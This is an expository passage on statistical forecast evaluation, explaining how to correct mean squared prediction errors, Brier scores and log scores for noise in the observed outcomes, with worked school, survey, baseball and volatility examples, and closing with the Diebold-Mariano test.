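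The benchmark forecasts that a school's future average will equal its average in the training years. The challenger moves this training average towards the overall mean, since an unusually high or low average is probably due in part to luck. Both forecasts are scored against the school's average over the remaining years.

After $k$ training years, the benchmark's squared error against the true level is $8/k$ on average. The challenger multiplies the school's distance from the overall mean by a weight $w$, which gives it an expected squared error of

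$$w^2\,\frac{8}{k} + (1-w)^2\,2.$$

The first term is the noise that remains in the forecast, and the second is the error from pulling schools that really are different towards the mean. The sum is smallest when

$$w = \frac{2}{2+8/k} = \frac{k}{k+4}.$$

This is the standard shrinkage formula, which Brown uses as the starting point for several of his methods. After one year the weight is 0.2, so if the overall mean is 50, a school that scored 55 gets a forecast of 51. The challenger's squared error is then 0.04 × 8 + 0.64 × 2 = 1.6, compared with 8 for the benchmark.

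The test average covers $8-k$ years and has a noise variance of $8/(8-k)$. Adding this to each squared error gives the raw MSPEs.

| Split after year | Benchmark error against true level | Challenger error against true level | Test noise variance | Benchmark raw MSPE | Challenger raw MSPE | Raw ratio | Noise share | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 1.60 | 1.14 | 9.14 | 2.74 | 0.300 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
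| 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 1.14 | 0.73 | 8.00 | 9.14 | 8.73 | 0.955 | 0.875 | 0.636 |

For the split after year 4, the formula gives (0.750 − 0.500)/(1 − 0.500) = 0.500. An analyst would work in this direction because she knows the raw MSPEs and the noise variance but can't observe the errors against the true level.

Shrinking does help less as the training period gets longer, because a seven-year average is already fairly accurate. The corrected improvement falls from 80 percent after one year of training to 36 percent after seven, but the raw improvement falls from 70 percent to less than 5. An analyst who saw only the raw figures would conclude that shrinking is hardly worthwhile after seven years. The benchmark's raw MSPE is even more misleading. It is 9.14 after both one year and seven years, although the actual squared error fell from 8 to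 1.14.

Raw ratios also depend on how the analyst groups the outcomes. If she scores the forecasts on each test year separately instead of on the test-period average, the noise variance is 8 at every split. For the split after year 1, the raw MSPEs are then 16 and 9.6, which raises their ratio from 0.30 to 0.60. The corrected ratio is 0.20 with either grouping, and the forecasts and data are the same.

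### Noise that persists

The derivation assumed that the noise in an outcome is unrelated to the forecast's error. This can fail if noise persists from one period to the next, because the forecast contains some of the earlier noise. In the no-change forecast of $y_{t+1}$, the error against the true level is $\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t-\varepsilon_t$. If successive noise values have a correlation of $\rho$, then

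$$\text{raw MSPE} = \text{squared error against the true level} + \sigma_\varepsilon^2(1-2\rho)$$

on average. With $\rho = 0.5$ there is nothing to subtract, because the outcome tends to repeat the noise that was in the forecast.

Suppose that the hiring survey replaces half of its firms each quarter, so that every firm takes part twice in a row. If the firms' plans change slowly, the noise in neighbouring quarters could have a correlation of about 0.5. The no-change method then needs no correction, and its squared error stays at 6.5. The running average of $n$ quarters gives the latest quarter's noise a weight of only $1/n$, so the amount to subtract is $4(1-1/n)$, which averages 3.2 over the four forecasts. This lowers its squared error from 8.5 to 5.3, so the running average becomes the better method. The no-change method had the lower raw MSPE because its forecasts reproduced noise that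 carried over into the next quarter.

Cole (1969), in *Data Errors and Forecasting Accuracy*, worked out these effects for forecasts of US gross national product (GNP) and its components in 1953–63. She measured the errors in the government's preliminary figures by their later revisions. She distinguished the error a forecast would have had if made from final data, the actual forecast's error against the final outcome, and its error against the preliminary outcome.

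The correction rightly leaves the effect of errors in the forecaster's own data in the MSPE, because those errors make the forecasts worse. Cole found that a no-change forecast of annual GNP had a root mean squared error of \$28.4 billion when it started from the preliminary figures available at the time, and \$22.9 billion when it started from revised figures.

Errors in the outcomes distort only the measurement of forecast error. In Cole's data, they met neither condition for simply subtracting the noise. Preliminary GNP was too low by \$11 billion on average, so the noise did not have mean zero. The errors were also serially correlated, at 0.57 for GNP and 0.84 for personal consumption.

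Some researchers had scored forecasts against preliminary figures, hoping that the errors in the forecast and the outcome would cancel. Cole showed that they cancel exactly only if the errors persist perfectly and the forecast passes on the full error in the latest figures. For nine sets of forecasts in which she had found no sign that data errors reduced accuracy, this approach implied that the errors had reduced it by 70 percent on average.

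When better outcomes exist, using them is safer than correcting poor ones. An analyst with several data vintages can score each forecast against a later, revised vintage, but needs to check that the revised series still measures the same thing. The 1965 revision that Cole used had removed consumers' interest payments from GNP, so Cole had to add them back before comparing.

### Noise in measured volatility

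Financial economists who forecast volatility have noisy test outcomes because they cannot observe a price's true volatility on a given day. They usually use realised volatility instead, the sum of squared returns over short intervals, as Pollok also did. Shorter intervals reduce the noise up to a point, but at very short intervals the mechanics of trading distort the prices.

Andersen, Bollerslev and Meddahi (2005), in *Correcting the Errors*, showed how to estimate the noise variance from the same returns. If a short-interval return $r_i$ is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $v_i$, its square has a variance of $2v_i^2$, while its fourth power has an expected value of $3v_i^2$. Two thirds of the sum of fourth powers,

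$$\frac{2}{3}\sum_i r_i^4,$$

therefore estimates the noise variance of that day's realised volatility. Averaging this over all days gives the amount to subtract.

They applied the correction to the $R^2$ from regressing realised volatility on forecasts. The noise adds variance to the outcomes that no forecast could explain, so they divided the $R^2$ by the share of the outcomes' variance that is not noise. This is the earlier formula for the improvement, $(1-r)/(1-s)$, with the mean of the outcomes as the benchmark. The forecasts came from a regression on the previous five days' realised volatility, measured with half-hourly returns.

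| Mark/dollar volatility | Raw $R^2$ | Corrected $R^2$ | Implied noise share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day ahead, 1986–96 (fitted data) | 0.219 | 0.314 | 0.30 |
| One day ahead, 1996–99 (out of sample) | 0.158 | 0.200 | 0.21 |
| Ten days ahead, 1986–96 (fitted data) | 0.374 | 0.411 | 0.09 |
| Ten days ahead, 1996–99 (out of sample) | 0.168 | 0.182 | 0.08 |

The noise matters less over ten days because much of it averages out, while calm and turbulent spells often last longer than that. In the raw figures for the fitted data, volatility looks far more predictable over ten days than over one, but the correction removes more than a third of that gap. Out of sample, the correction reverses the order, though the difference there is too small to mean much.

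The method also requires the noise to be unrelated to the true volatility. This is doubtful for share indices, which tend to become more volatile after they fall. Andersen and colleagues derived the extra term that such a relation would add and found that it was less than a thousandth of the main correction in every case they calculated, using share-index, bond and currency data. Their simulations also supported the method when returns were measured at least every half hour, including in models with a strong link between returns and volatility.

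### Probability forecasts

Even completely random noise in the outcomes can change the ranking of probability forecasts. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, pointed out that the usual scores favour forecasts of the observations rather than of the truth. These scores can also hide a real change in forecasting performance if the quality of the observations changes over time.

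Suppose that the true probability of a tornado is 10 percent, but observers miss 30 percent of tornadoes, so the records show one in only 7 percent of cases. One forecaster always says 10 percent and another always says 7. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Against the records, the correct forecast of 10 percent has an expected score of 0.0660, which is worse than the 0.0651 for the forecast of 7 percent. Against what really happened, the correct forecast has the better expected score, 0.0900 compared with 0.0909.

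The Brier score is a squared error, but subtracting a constant does not work here because the noise does not have mean zero. When a tornado occurs, the record can only err downwards. Ferro's solution is a new score whose expected value, given the truth, equals the ordinary score against the truth. Let $f$ be the forecast probability, $y$ the recorded outcome, $r_0$ the probability of recording an event that did not happen, and $r_1$ the probability of missing one that did. The corrected Brier score is

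$$(f-y)^2 + \frac{r_y\,(2f-1)(1-2y)}{1-r_0-r_1},$$

where $r_y$ is $r_0$ if $y=0$ and $r_1$ if $y=1$. In the tornado example $r_0 = 0$, so only the recorded tornadoes get a correction. It is 0.3 × 0.8/0.7 = 0.343 for the forecast of 10 percent and 0.369 for the forecast of 7 percent. Recorded tornadoes make up 7 percent of cases, so the average scores rise by 0.0240 and 0.0258, which gives 0.0900 and 0.0909, the scores against the truth.

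A forecast can also take the form of a whole distribution, for instance a normal one with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The logarithmic score, leaving out a constant, is $\tfrac12\log v + (y-m)^2/(2v)$, and again lower is better. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, give Ferro's correction for normally distributed noise, which subtracts the noise variance from the squared error:

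$$\tfrac12\log v + \frac{(y-m)^2-\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{2v}.$$

The amount subtracted now depends on $v$, so it differs between forecasts. Suppose the true level has a variance of 2 around a mean that both forecasters know, and the noise has a variance of 1. The correct forecast has $v = 2$, while one that matches the noisy observations has $v = 3$. Lower scores are better, so the wider forecast wins on the ordinary score, with 1.049 against 1.097, but the correct forecast wins on the corrected score, with 0.847 against 0.883.

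Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, propose another correction, which replaces the score with its expected value given the observation. It has the same average as Ferro's but varies less from one outcome to the next. However, the analyst has to specify how the true levels are distributed as well as how noisy the observations are. This is risky when one of the competing methods relies on the same assumption. In the school example, an analyst who underestimated how much schools really differ would shrink the test outcomes too far towards the overall mean, and so favour a challenger that made the same mistake.

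The choice of outcome data can matter a great deal when comparing forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI weather models with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It scores the forecast probabilities of record heat in 2022 against two standard reconstructions of the world's temperatures. The first contained about 796,000 records and the second about 623,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. Three days ahead, the AI models had better Brier scores on the first reconstruction, while the physics-based model did better on the second for the most extreme events.

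Ferro's Brier correction assumes that, given the truth, recording errors are unrelated to the forecast. This is implausible for temperature records, because a day just short of the record is more likely than a cool day to be misrecorded as a record and also tends to have a higher forecast probability. Wessel and colleagues therefore used an extended version that estimates the error rates separately for ten ranges of the forecast probability. With that correction, the AI models scored better on both reconstructions. Each reconstruction was treated as the truth in turn, so the correction accounts for their disagreements but not for any errors they share. The AI models also scored better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which is more persuasive because neither model had trained on those measurements directly.

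### When to leave the noise in

The raw MSPE is the right measure for users who are affected by the observed outcome, including its noise. If a contract pays out according to the published hiring figure, a sampling error costs the forecaster as much as a mistake about the true level. Brown notes that his uncorrected sum of squares is itself an estimate of the prediction error. A team that pays a bonus based on a player's second-half batting average should use that sum to predict the average, but the corrected one to judge how good the player is.

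In the school example, for an official who must predict each school's score in year 8, shrinking lowers the mean squared error by less than 5 percent, and the correction does not change that. For a parent who wants to know how good the schools are, shrinking lowers the error by 36 percent. Both should use the challenger, since the two methods rank the same either way, but they may disagree about whether it is worth paying for.

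The two kinds of user may need different probability forecasts. An insurer that pays only for recorded tornadoes should prefer the forecast of 7 percent. Slides from a forecast-verification workshop, ECMWF (2007), describe a choice between adding the observation error to the forecast, which attributes that error to the forecast, and treating the observation as wrong. They warn that the distinction matters for forecasts of whether an event will happen.

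The analyst also has to decide what counts as noise. If a flu outbreak lowers a school's results one year, the pupils really did know less on the day, so someone interested in that year's performance should count the drop as part of the true level. Someone interested in the school's long-run quality could treat the drop as noise and subtract a larger variance from the error.

Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, treat everything unpredictable about an outcome as noise. They split the out-of-sample MSPE into the error in estimating the predictable part and an "irreducible" variance. From this they derive a lower bound on how predictable an outcome would be to someone who knew the true model. For US stock-market returns the bound is at least 20 percent of the variance, although their forecasts had a negative out-of-sample $R^2$. The bound assumes that the unpredictable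 part is independent and identically distributed, which is doubtful for stock returns because their volatility changes over time. Even if the bound holds, an investor cannot profit from predictability that no available method can find, and her returns include the irreducible part, so her forecasts should be judged by their raw MSPE.

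## Estimating the noise variance from the full sample

Brown could calculate the noise variance of a batting average from the number of at-bats using binomial theory, so he did not have to estimate it. Later studies that reused his baseball data, such as *Group-Linear Empirical Bayes Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Normal Mean* (2015) and *Optimal shrinkage estimation in heteroscedastic hierarchical linear models* (2015), subtract the same known amount. Most outcomes have no such formula. In the school example, an analyst with real scores would not know that the noise variance is 8 and would have to estimate it.

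The analyst can estimate the noise variance from all eight years, because the training years contain the same kind of noise as the test period. The test period alone is often too short. If the split comes after year 7, each school has only one score in the test period, which is not enough to estimate how much its scores vary around its true level.

If the noise is normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimate is $\sqrt{2/\nu}$ times the variance, where $\nu$ is the number of degrees of freedom. A school with $n$ scores contributes $n-1$ degrees of freedom, because estimating its average uses up one. With 100 schools, the standard errors are as follows.

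| Split after year | Standard error, test years only | Standard error, all eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| 7 | No estimate possible | 5.3% |

Pooling helps most with a late split, which is also when noise makes up most of the raw MSPE.

### From yearly scores to the amount subtracted

The calculation has four steps.

1. For each school, add up the squared deviations of its yearly scores from its own eight-year average, and divide by 7.
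2. Average the results over all schools to get the noise variance of one yearly score.
3. Scale this variance to each test outcome. For an average of $n$ independent years, divide by $n$.
4. Average the scaled variances over the test outcomes and subtract the result from every method's raw MSPE.

With $N$ schools, $T$ years and a test outcome that averages $n_i$ years for school $i$, this is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{N(T-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_{it}-\bar y_i)^2,\qquad \text{corrected MSPE}=\text{raw MSPE}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n_i}.$$

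Suppose one school scored 50, 54, 47 and 53 in the training years and 52, 57, 51 and 56 in the test years. Its eight-year average is 52.5 and its squared deviations add up to 74, so its variance is 74/7 = 10.6. One school's figure is very imprecise, but the average over 100 schools should be close to 8.

Dividing by 8 instead of 7 in the first step is an easy mistake to make because some software does it by default. The estimate would then average 7 instead of 8. With the split after year 4, the analyst would subtract 1.75 instead of 2 from raw MSPEs of 4 and 3, and the corrected ratio would be 1.25/2.25 = 0.556 instead of 0.500. The error is larger if she uses only the four test years, because dividing by 4 instead of 3 gives a variance of 6 and a ratio of 0.600.

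The third step needs more care when the outcomes are averages over different numbers of observations. In *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation of Fixed Effects in Linear Panel Data Models*, Kwon (2025) estimates how much individual teachers in New York City raise their pupils' test scores. A teacher's result for one year is an average over the class, so its noise variance is the variance per pupil divided by the class size. Kwon's theory treats the noise variance as known, but in practice he uses a consistent estimate, which approaches the true value as the data grow.

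Class sizes in Kwon's data average about 24.5, with a standard deviation of 11.7. The analyst should divide the variance per pupil by each class's size and then average the results. Dividing by the average class size would remove too little noise, because small classes raise the average noise variance more than large ones lower it. If half the classes had 13 pupils and half had 36, the average noise variance would be 5.2 percent of the variance per pupil, but dividing by 24.5 gives 4.1 percent.

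Unequal sizes also change the first step when the variance comes from repeated averages rather than individual pupils. Each squared deviation then needs a weight equal to the number of observations behind it. For unit $i$ with $m_i$ averages, the variance per observation is

$$\hat\sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{m_i-1}\sum_t n_{it}\,(y_{it}-\bar y_i)^2,$$

where $\bar y_i$ is an average with the same weights. Banerjee, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data*, calculate a version of this for 932 baseball players, each with at least five half-seasons between 2002 and 2011. They use it in forecasting the players' 2012 batting averages, but when they score the forecasts they subtract the binomial variance, as Brown did.

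Their paper also appears to contain a scaling mistake. For ordinary batting averages, the printed formula subtracts $p(1-p)/(4N)$ instead of $p(1-p)/N$. If their calculations followed it, three quarters of the noise stayed in the error.

All these estimates need several observations of the same true level. The hiring survey has only one figure per quarter, and the true level moves between quarters, so the variance of its eight figures, 7.7, includes those movements as well as the noise. Subtracting it from the no-change method's raw MSPE of 6.5 would give −1.2. The noise variance for this survey has to come from the 300 answers within each quarter, as it does in the binomial formula.

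### Reusing the test data

The corrected MSPE is unbiased if the pooled variance estimate is unbiased and the test noise is unrelated to the forecasts. This holds even though the pooled estimate uses the same test outcomes as the raw MSPE, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, whether or not the two quantities are related.

The overlap does tie the two quantities together. For a split after year 4, a school's sum of squares over all eight years is

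$$\text{sum within years 1–4}+\text{sum within years 5–8}+2\,(\bar y_{\text{test}}-\bar y_{\text{train}})^2.$$

For the school above, this is 30 + 26 + 2 × 3² = 74. The benchmark forecasts that the test average will equal the training average, so the last bracket is its forecast error. If chance makes the benchmark's raw MSPE 1 point too high, the pooled estimate rises by 2/7 and the amount subtracted rises by a quarter of that, or 0.07.

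The corrected MSPE is also unbiased only on average over possible training samples. Any one study has a single training sample, and if those years happened to be noisier than usual, the pooled variance is too high and the analyst subtracts too much. An estimate from the test years alone avoids this because it is right on average for the forecasts actually made, but it is less precise. With many schools the difference is small, because training records that are more noisy and less noisy than usual largely cancel out.

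The corrected ratio is biased even when both corrected MSPEs are unbiased. Suppose the raw MSPEs are exactly 4 and 3, and the estimated amount to subtract is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5. The ratio is then either 0.60 or 0.33, which average 0.47 instead of the correct 0.50. Chance variation in the raw MSPEs also biases the ratio. Both biases shrink as the number of schools grows, but more slowly when the noise share is high.

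Pooling is also not a form of leakage, as long as the estimate is used only for scoring. The forecasts are already fixed by then, and the analyst subtracts the same amount from every method's mean squared error, so the estimate cannot change their ranking. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (2023) reuses outcomes in a similar way. It splits the data to measure the model's error, but uses the variance of all the observed outcomes to calculate the expected squared error of the benchmark, which predicts their average. That variance includes real differences between outcomes as well as noise, but it too is used only for scoring.

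Leakage does occur if a forecast uses the pooled estimate. The challenger in the school example is at risk because its shrinkage weight depends on the noise variance. At a split after year 4, a forecaster could have estimated that variance only from years 1 to 4. The analyst therefore needs two estimates, one from the training years for the forecasts and one from all the years for the scoring, and should keep them separate in her code. Any noise variance used in tuning must also come from data available at the time of the forecast. Kwon follows this rule when he chooses his forecasting weights by minimising a noise-corrected error for the latest year in the data, then uses them to forecast the year after.

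### True levels that move

The pooled estimate assumes that each school's true level stays the same for all eight years. If the level changes, the estimate includes some of that change as noise.

Suppose that between years 4 and 5 each school's true level shifts by a random amount with mean zero and variance 1. The term $2(\bar y_{\text{test}}-\bar y_{\text{train}})^2$ then grows by 2 on average, which raises the pooled variance from 8 to 8 + 2/7 = 8.286, so the analyst subtracts 2.071 instead of 2. The shift also raises the two forecasts' errors against the true level from 2 and 1 to 3 and 2. Their correct ratio is therefore 0.667, and the pooled estimate gives 0.659.

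The error is small here because the shift is small compared with the noise, but the analyst can easily avoid it by computing each school's variance separately within the training years and within the test years, then pooling the two. This removes the term that contains the shift. It also leaves one fewer degree of freedom per school, which raises the standard error with 100 schools from 5.3 to 5.8 percent. For the school above, the estimate becomes (30 + 26)/6 = 9.3. With normally distributed noise, this estimate is also unrelated to the forecast errors, because the deviations within each period are independent of the period averages.

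Gradual changes in the true level are harder to remove because they also happen within each period. If the level changes every year by an independent amount with variance 1, the pooled estimate averages 9.5 and the within-period estimate 8.83. A better estimate is half the average squared difference between scores in successive years. It equals the noise variance when levels are constant, and here it averages 8.5.

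Brown checked for movement of this kind even though his noise variance came from a formula. He divided the difference between each player's results in the two halves of the season by the standard deviation implied by the formula. If abilities are constant and the formula is right, these ratios should follow a standard normal distribution. For 496 players they came close, though a test for departure from that distribution gave a p-value of 0.046. Over spans of ten days, however, 32 of 419 players varied more than the formula allows. The binomial variance is therefore a reasonable estimate for half a season, but would be less reliable for test outcomes covering ten days.

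### Noise that persists from year to year

Comparing neighbouring years is a poor choice if the noise itself persists. Suppose the noise follows a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5, so that each year's noise equals half the previous year's plus a new independent shock, and its variance is still 8. The noise in scores $k$ years apart then has a correlation of $0.5^k$, and averaging removes less of it. The variance of a four-year average is

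$$\frac{8}{4}\left[1+2\left(\tfrac34\times0.5+\tfrac24\times0.25+\tfrac14\times0.125\right)\right]=4.125,$$

which is 2.06 times what the rule of dividing by 4 gives.

Two further errors come on top of this. Scores within a school stay closer together when the noise persists, so the pooled estimate of the yearly variance averages only 6.28 instead of 8. And the training and test noise are now correlated, which makes the forecasts look better than they are. For this case, Kwon's corrected error adds back twice the covariance between the forecast and the test noise:

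$$(y-\hat y)^2-\sigma_\varepsilon^2+2\,\text{Cov}(\hat y,\varepsilon).$$

In the school example, the noise in the training average and the noise in the test average have a covariance of 0.88. The benchmark gives the training average full weight, so its covariance with the test noise is also 0.88. The challenger gives that average a weight of one half, so its covariance is 0.44. The next table shows the corrected errors if the analyst deals with only some of these problems.

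| Correction | Benchmark | Challenger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw MSPE) | 6.49 | 4.78 | 0.74 |
| Pooled variance divided by 4 | 4.92 | 3.21 | 0.65 |
| Correct variance of the test average | 2.37 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Correct variance and covariance | 4.13 | 1.53 | 0.37 |

Treating the years as independent removes too little noise, so the challenger's error appears 35 percent lower than the benchmark's instead of 63 percent. Estimating the variance correctly but ignoring the covariance exaggerates the challenger's advantage.

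To help tell persistent noise from moving levels, the analyst can calculate half the average squared difference between scores one year apart, two years apart, and so on. The expected values in the school example would be as follows.

| | 1 year apart | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant levels, independent noise | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Levels drift with a yearly variance of 1 | 8.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
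| Constant levels, noise with coefficient 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |

A flat row supports the simple estimate. If the values rise in a straight line, extending the line back to zero years gives the noise variance, here 8. If they rise and level off, the level they approach is the noise variance. For a first-order autoregression, the second value divided by the first is 1 plus the coefficient. Here 6/4 = 1.5, so the coefficient is 0.5 and the variance is 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8.

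With only eight years per school, the values for longer gaps are based on few pairs, and some patterns will be ambiguous. A true level that moves away from normal for a few years and then returns produces the same differences as persistent noise. The scores alone can't distinguish the two, so the analyst has to decide which one she wants the forecasts to predict.

### Shocks that a whole class or school shares

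An analyst with pupil-level data can estimate the noise variance without comparing years, by dividing the variance among pupils in the same class by the class size. Kwon has 174,239 pupil-year records, enough to estimate the variance per pupil with a sampling error well below 1 percent if, as he assumes, the pupils' errors are independent and equally variable.

It misses anything that affects the whole class at once. Kane mentions a dog barking in the parking lot on the day of the test, which can lower every pupil's score. This barely changes the differences between pupils, and a larger class does not average it out.

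For North Carolina elementary schools of average size, Kane and Staiger's *Improving School Accountability Measures* attributed 28 percent of the variance in fifth-grade reading scores to sampling variation, the chance of which pupils are in the grade that year. Another 10 percent or so came from other sources that did not persist. If both count as noise, dividing the pupil variance by the number of pupils misses about a quarter of the noise variance.

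We can calculate the effect on a comparison by assuming that the remaining 62 percent is a constant true level. If the total variance is 100 and the benchmark uses each school's score from last year as its forecast, its mean squared error against the true level is 38 and its raw MSPE is 76. Shrinking last year's score towards the overall mean with the best weight, 0.62, lowers these to 23.6 and 61.6. The correct ratio is therefore 23.6/38 = 0.62. Subtracting only the sampling variation, 28, from the raw MSPEs gives 33.6/48 = 0.70.

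The variance estimated by comparing years includes both kinds of noise and any drift. If it is much larger than the pupil-level estimate, something besides sampling variation is contributing to it. Which variance to subtract depends on how the true level is defined. Kwon's model allows each teacher's effect to differ from year to year, so a disturbance shared by a whole class is part of that year's effect, and the pupil-level variance is the right one to subtract.

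Some shocks, such as an unusually hard test, affect every school. They inflate the year-to-year variance and do not average out over schools. If the aim is to forecast how schools compare with one another, the analyst can first subtract each year's overall average from the scores and the forecasts. This reduces the degrees of freedom slightly, from $N(T-1)$ to $(N-1)(T-1)$, or from 700 to 693 with 100 schools.

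### Noise that changes over time

Pooling also assumes that the training and test years are equally noisy. A longer exam paper or a change in marking could break this assumption. In the next table, the average yearly noise variance stays at 8 and the challenger's weight stays at one half, but the variance can differ between the two periods. The pooled estimate is 8 in every row, so the analyst always subtracts 2.

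| Yearly noise variance, training then test | Benchmark raw MSPE | Challenger raw MSPE | Correct amount to subtract | Correct ratio | Ratio after subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4, 12 | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 12, 4 | 4.00 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

These errors are much larger than those from the small shift in true levels, so this assumption is worth checking. The simplest check is to compare the variance within the training years with the variance within the test years. With 100 schools and four years in each period, the ratio of the two has a standard error of about 0.12 if the noise has not changed. A ratio of 1.5 would be strong evidence of a change, and the analyst should then use the test years alone. A ratio of 1.1 would be weak evidence either way, and she could report the corrected result with both estimates.

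If there are too few test years for that, a model of the variance can help. *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models* (Liu, Moon and Schorfheide, 2017) forecasts the revenues of several hundred US bank holding companies from short histories. It lets the variance of the unpredictable shocks depend on the year and on each bank's observed characteristics, through a few coefficients shared by all the banks. These shocks are real changes in revenue, not measurement noise, but an analyst could model the noise variance the same way, for instance as a function of the number of pupils and the test version.

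When some outcomes are much noisier than others, she can also give them less weight. Besides Brown's corrected measure, Banerjee and colleagues report one that divides each player's squared error by the noise variance, $1/(4N)$, instead of subtracting it. The two measures ranked the methods differently. For all players together, the corrected error of forecasting with each player's long-run average was 0.352 times that of the naive forecast, against 0.463 for a more elaborate statistical method. On the weighted measure, the elaborate method was slightly ahead, 0.668 to 0.676. The weights caused the reversal by making players with many at-bats count for more. Leaving the noise in adds the same amount to both methods' errors, so it cannot change their order.

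### High noise shares and negative values

Even a good variance estimate has some error, and the effect on the corrected ratio depends on the noise share $s$. If the estimate is too high by a small fraction $e$, the corrected ratio $c$ falls by about

$$(1-c)\,\frac{s}{1-s}\,e.$$

The factor $s/(1-s)$ is 1 when noise makes up half of the benchmark's raw MSPE and 7 when it makes up 87.5 percent. The table below shows the effects of a 5 percent error in the variance, which is typical with 100 schools. The last column assumes normally distributed scores.

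| Split after year | Noise share | Correct ratio | Ratio if variance is 5% too low | Ratio if variance is 5% too high | Benchmark's corrected MSPE (standard error, 100 schools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 8.0 (1.3) |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 2.0 (0.5) |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 1.1 (1.2) |

After year 7, the benchmark's corrected MSPE has a standard error larger than its expected value. A ratio with such an uncertain denominator is not worth reporting. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the expected value would take about 2,750 schools.

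The pitchers in Brown's data are a real example of a high noise share. They bat rarely, and forecasting the group's average for each of them gave a total squared error of about 0.67, of which 0.58, or 86 percent, was noise. After the correction, this forecast's error was 0.127 times that of the naive forecast. If the noise variance were 10 percent above the binomial figure, the ratio would be about 0.05. For the other players, the noise share was 76 percent, and the same change would lower the ratio from 0.38 to about 0.29.

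In small samples the corrected MSPE can easily be negative. With 25 schools and a split after year 7, the challenger's corrected MSPE has an expected value of 0.73 and a standard error of about 2.3, so it would be negative around 40 percent of the time. The analyst should report the negative number with its standard error, because setting negative values to zero would raise the average result to about 1.3, nearly twice the true figure.

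A negative corrected MSPE means only that the raw MSPE was smaller than the estimated noise variance, usually by chance. If it is negative by several standard errors, then probably either the variance estimate is too high, perhaps because of drift, or the forecasts share some of the test noise.

Ratios of negative corrected MSPEs are meaningless. For example, values of −0.2 and −0.4 have a ratio of 0.5, as if the first method had halved the error, but the first method has the larger MSPE. The difference between the two MSPEs is still usable because the correction does not affect it.

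### A bootstrap over schools

The uncertainty in the corrected ratio comes from the test outcomes, the forecasts and the variance estimate. A bootstrap can account for all three at once.

1. Draw 100 schools at random from the 100 in the data, with replacement, and keep all eight years of each school drawn.
2. Recompute both raw MSPEs and the noise variance from the drawn schools.
3. Subtract, and record the two corrected MSPEs, their difference and their ratio.
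4. Repeat perhaps 2,000 times, and use the middle 95 percent of the recorded values as an interval.

Drawing whole schools preserves any correlation between a school's years. Re-estimating the variance in every draw accounts for the error in the pooled estimate and for its tendency to rise and fall with the raw MSPEs, which are computed partly from the same scores. If the methods estimate anything from all the schools together, such as the overall mean or the shrinkage weight, the analyst should also re-fit the methods in each draw. Otherwise the interval applies only to the forecasts from the original fit.

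For the split after year 4 with 100 schools, the corrected ratio has a standard error of about 0.14, so the interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 100 test outcomes, so the interval would be almost as wide if the analyst knew the noise variance exactly. For the split after year 7, many draws would have a corrected benchmark MSPE near or below zero. When more than a few percent of draws are like this, an interval for the difference is more informative than one for the ratio.

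Brown used simulated seasons to judge the uncertainty of his ratios. The corrected totals varied considerably between simulations, while the ratios were more stable. Still, for players other than pitchers, the difference between two methods' ratios had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.20. The six methods that beat the naive forecast had ratios between 0.36 and 0.40 in the real data, so Brown doubted that their order would hold in another season, though the naive forecast's last place was beyond doubt.

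*Group-Linear Empirical Bayes Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Normal Mean* instead reshuffles the baseball data 1,000 times and averages the corrected ratios. This reduces the influence of any single division of the season, but every reshuffle contains the same players, so it does not show how much the result would change with different players.

The bootstrap also assumes that the schools are independent. If schools in the same district use the same curriculum or are affected by the same bad winter, the analyst should resample whole districts, and with only five or six districts the interval will be unreliable. Resampling also doesn't correct a biased variance estimate. If true levels drift or the noise persists, the same bias appears in every draw, and the interval will be centred on the wrong value however many schools there are.

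## Testing whether a difference is more than chance

Even if two methods are equally accurate on average, chance will usually give one of them a lower MSPE. In the hiring survey, the no-change method's raw MSPE was 2 squared percentage points below the running average's, but the comparison used only four outcomes. A significance test compares such a difference with the variation expected from chance alone.

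### The Diebold-Mariano statistic

For each outcome, the analyst subtracts method 2's squared error from method 1's:

$$d_t = e_{1t}^2 - e_{2t}^2.$$

A positive value means that method 2 was closer. The average of these values, $\bar d$, is the difference between the two MSPEs. The Diebold-Mariano statistic divides it by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of outcomes. If the $d_t$ are unrelated to one another, $\hat V$ is simply their variance. When the methods are equally accurate and $n$ is large, the statistic has roughly a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

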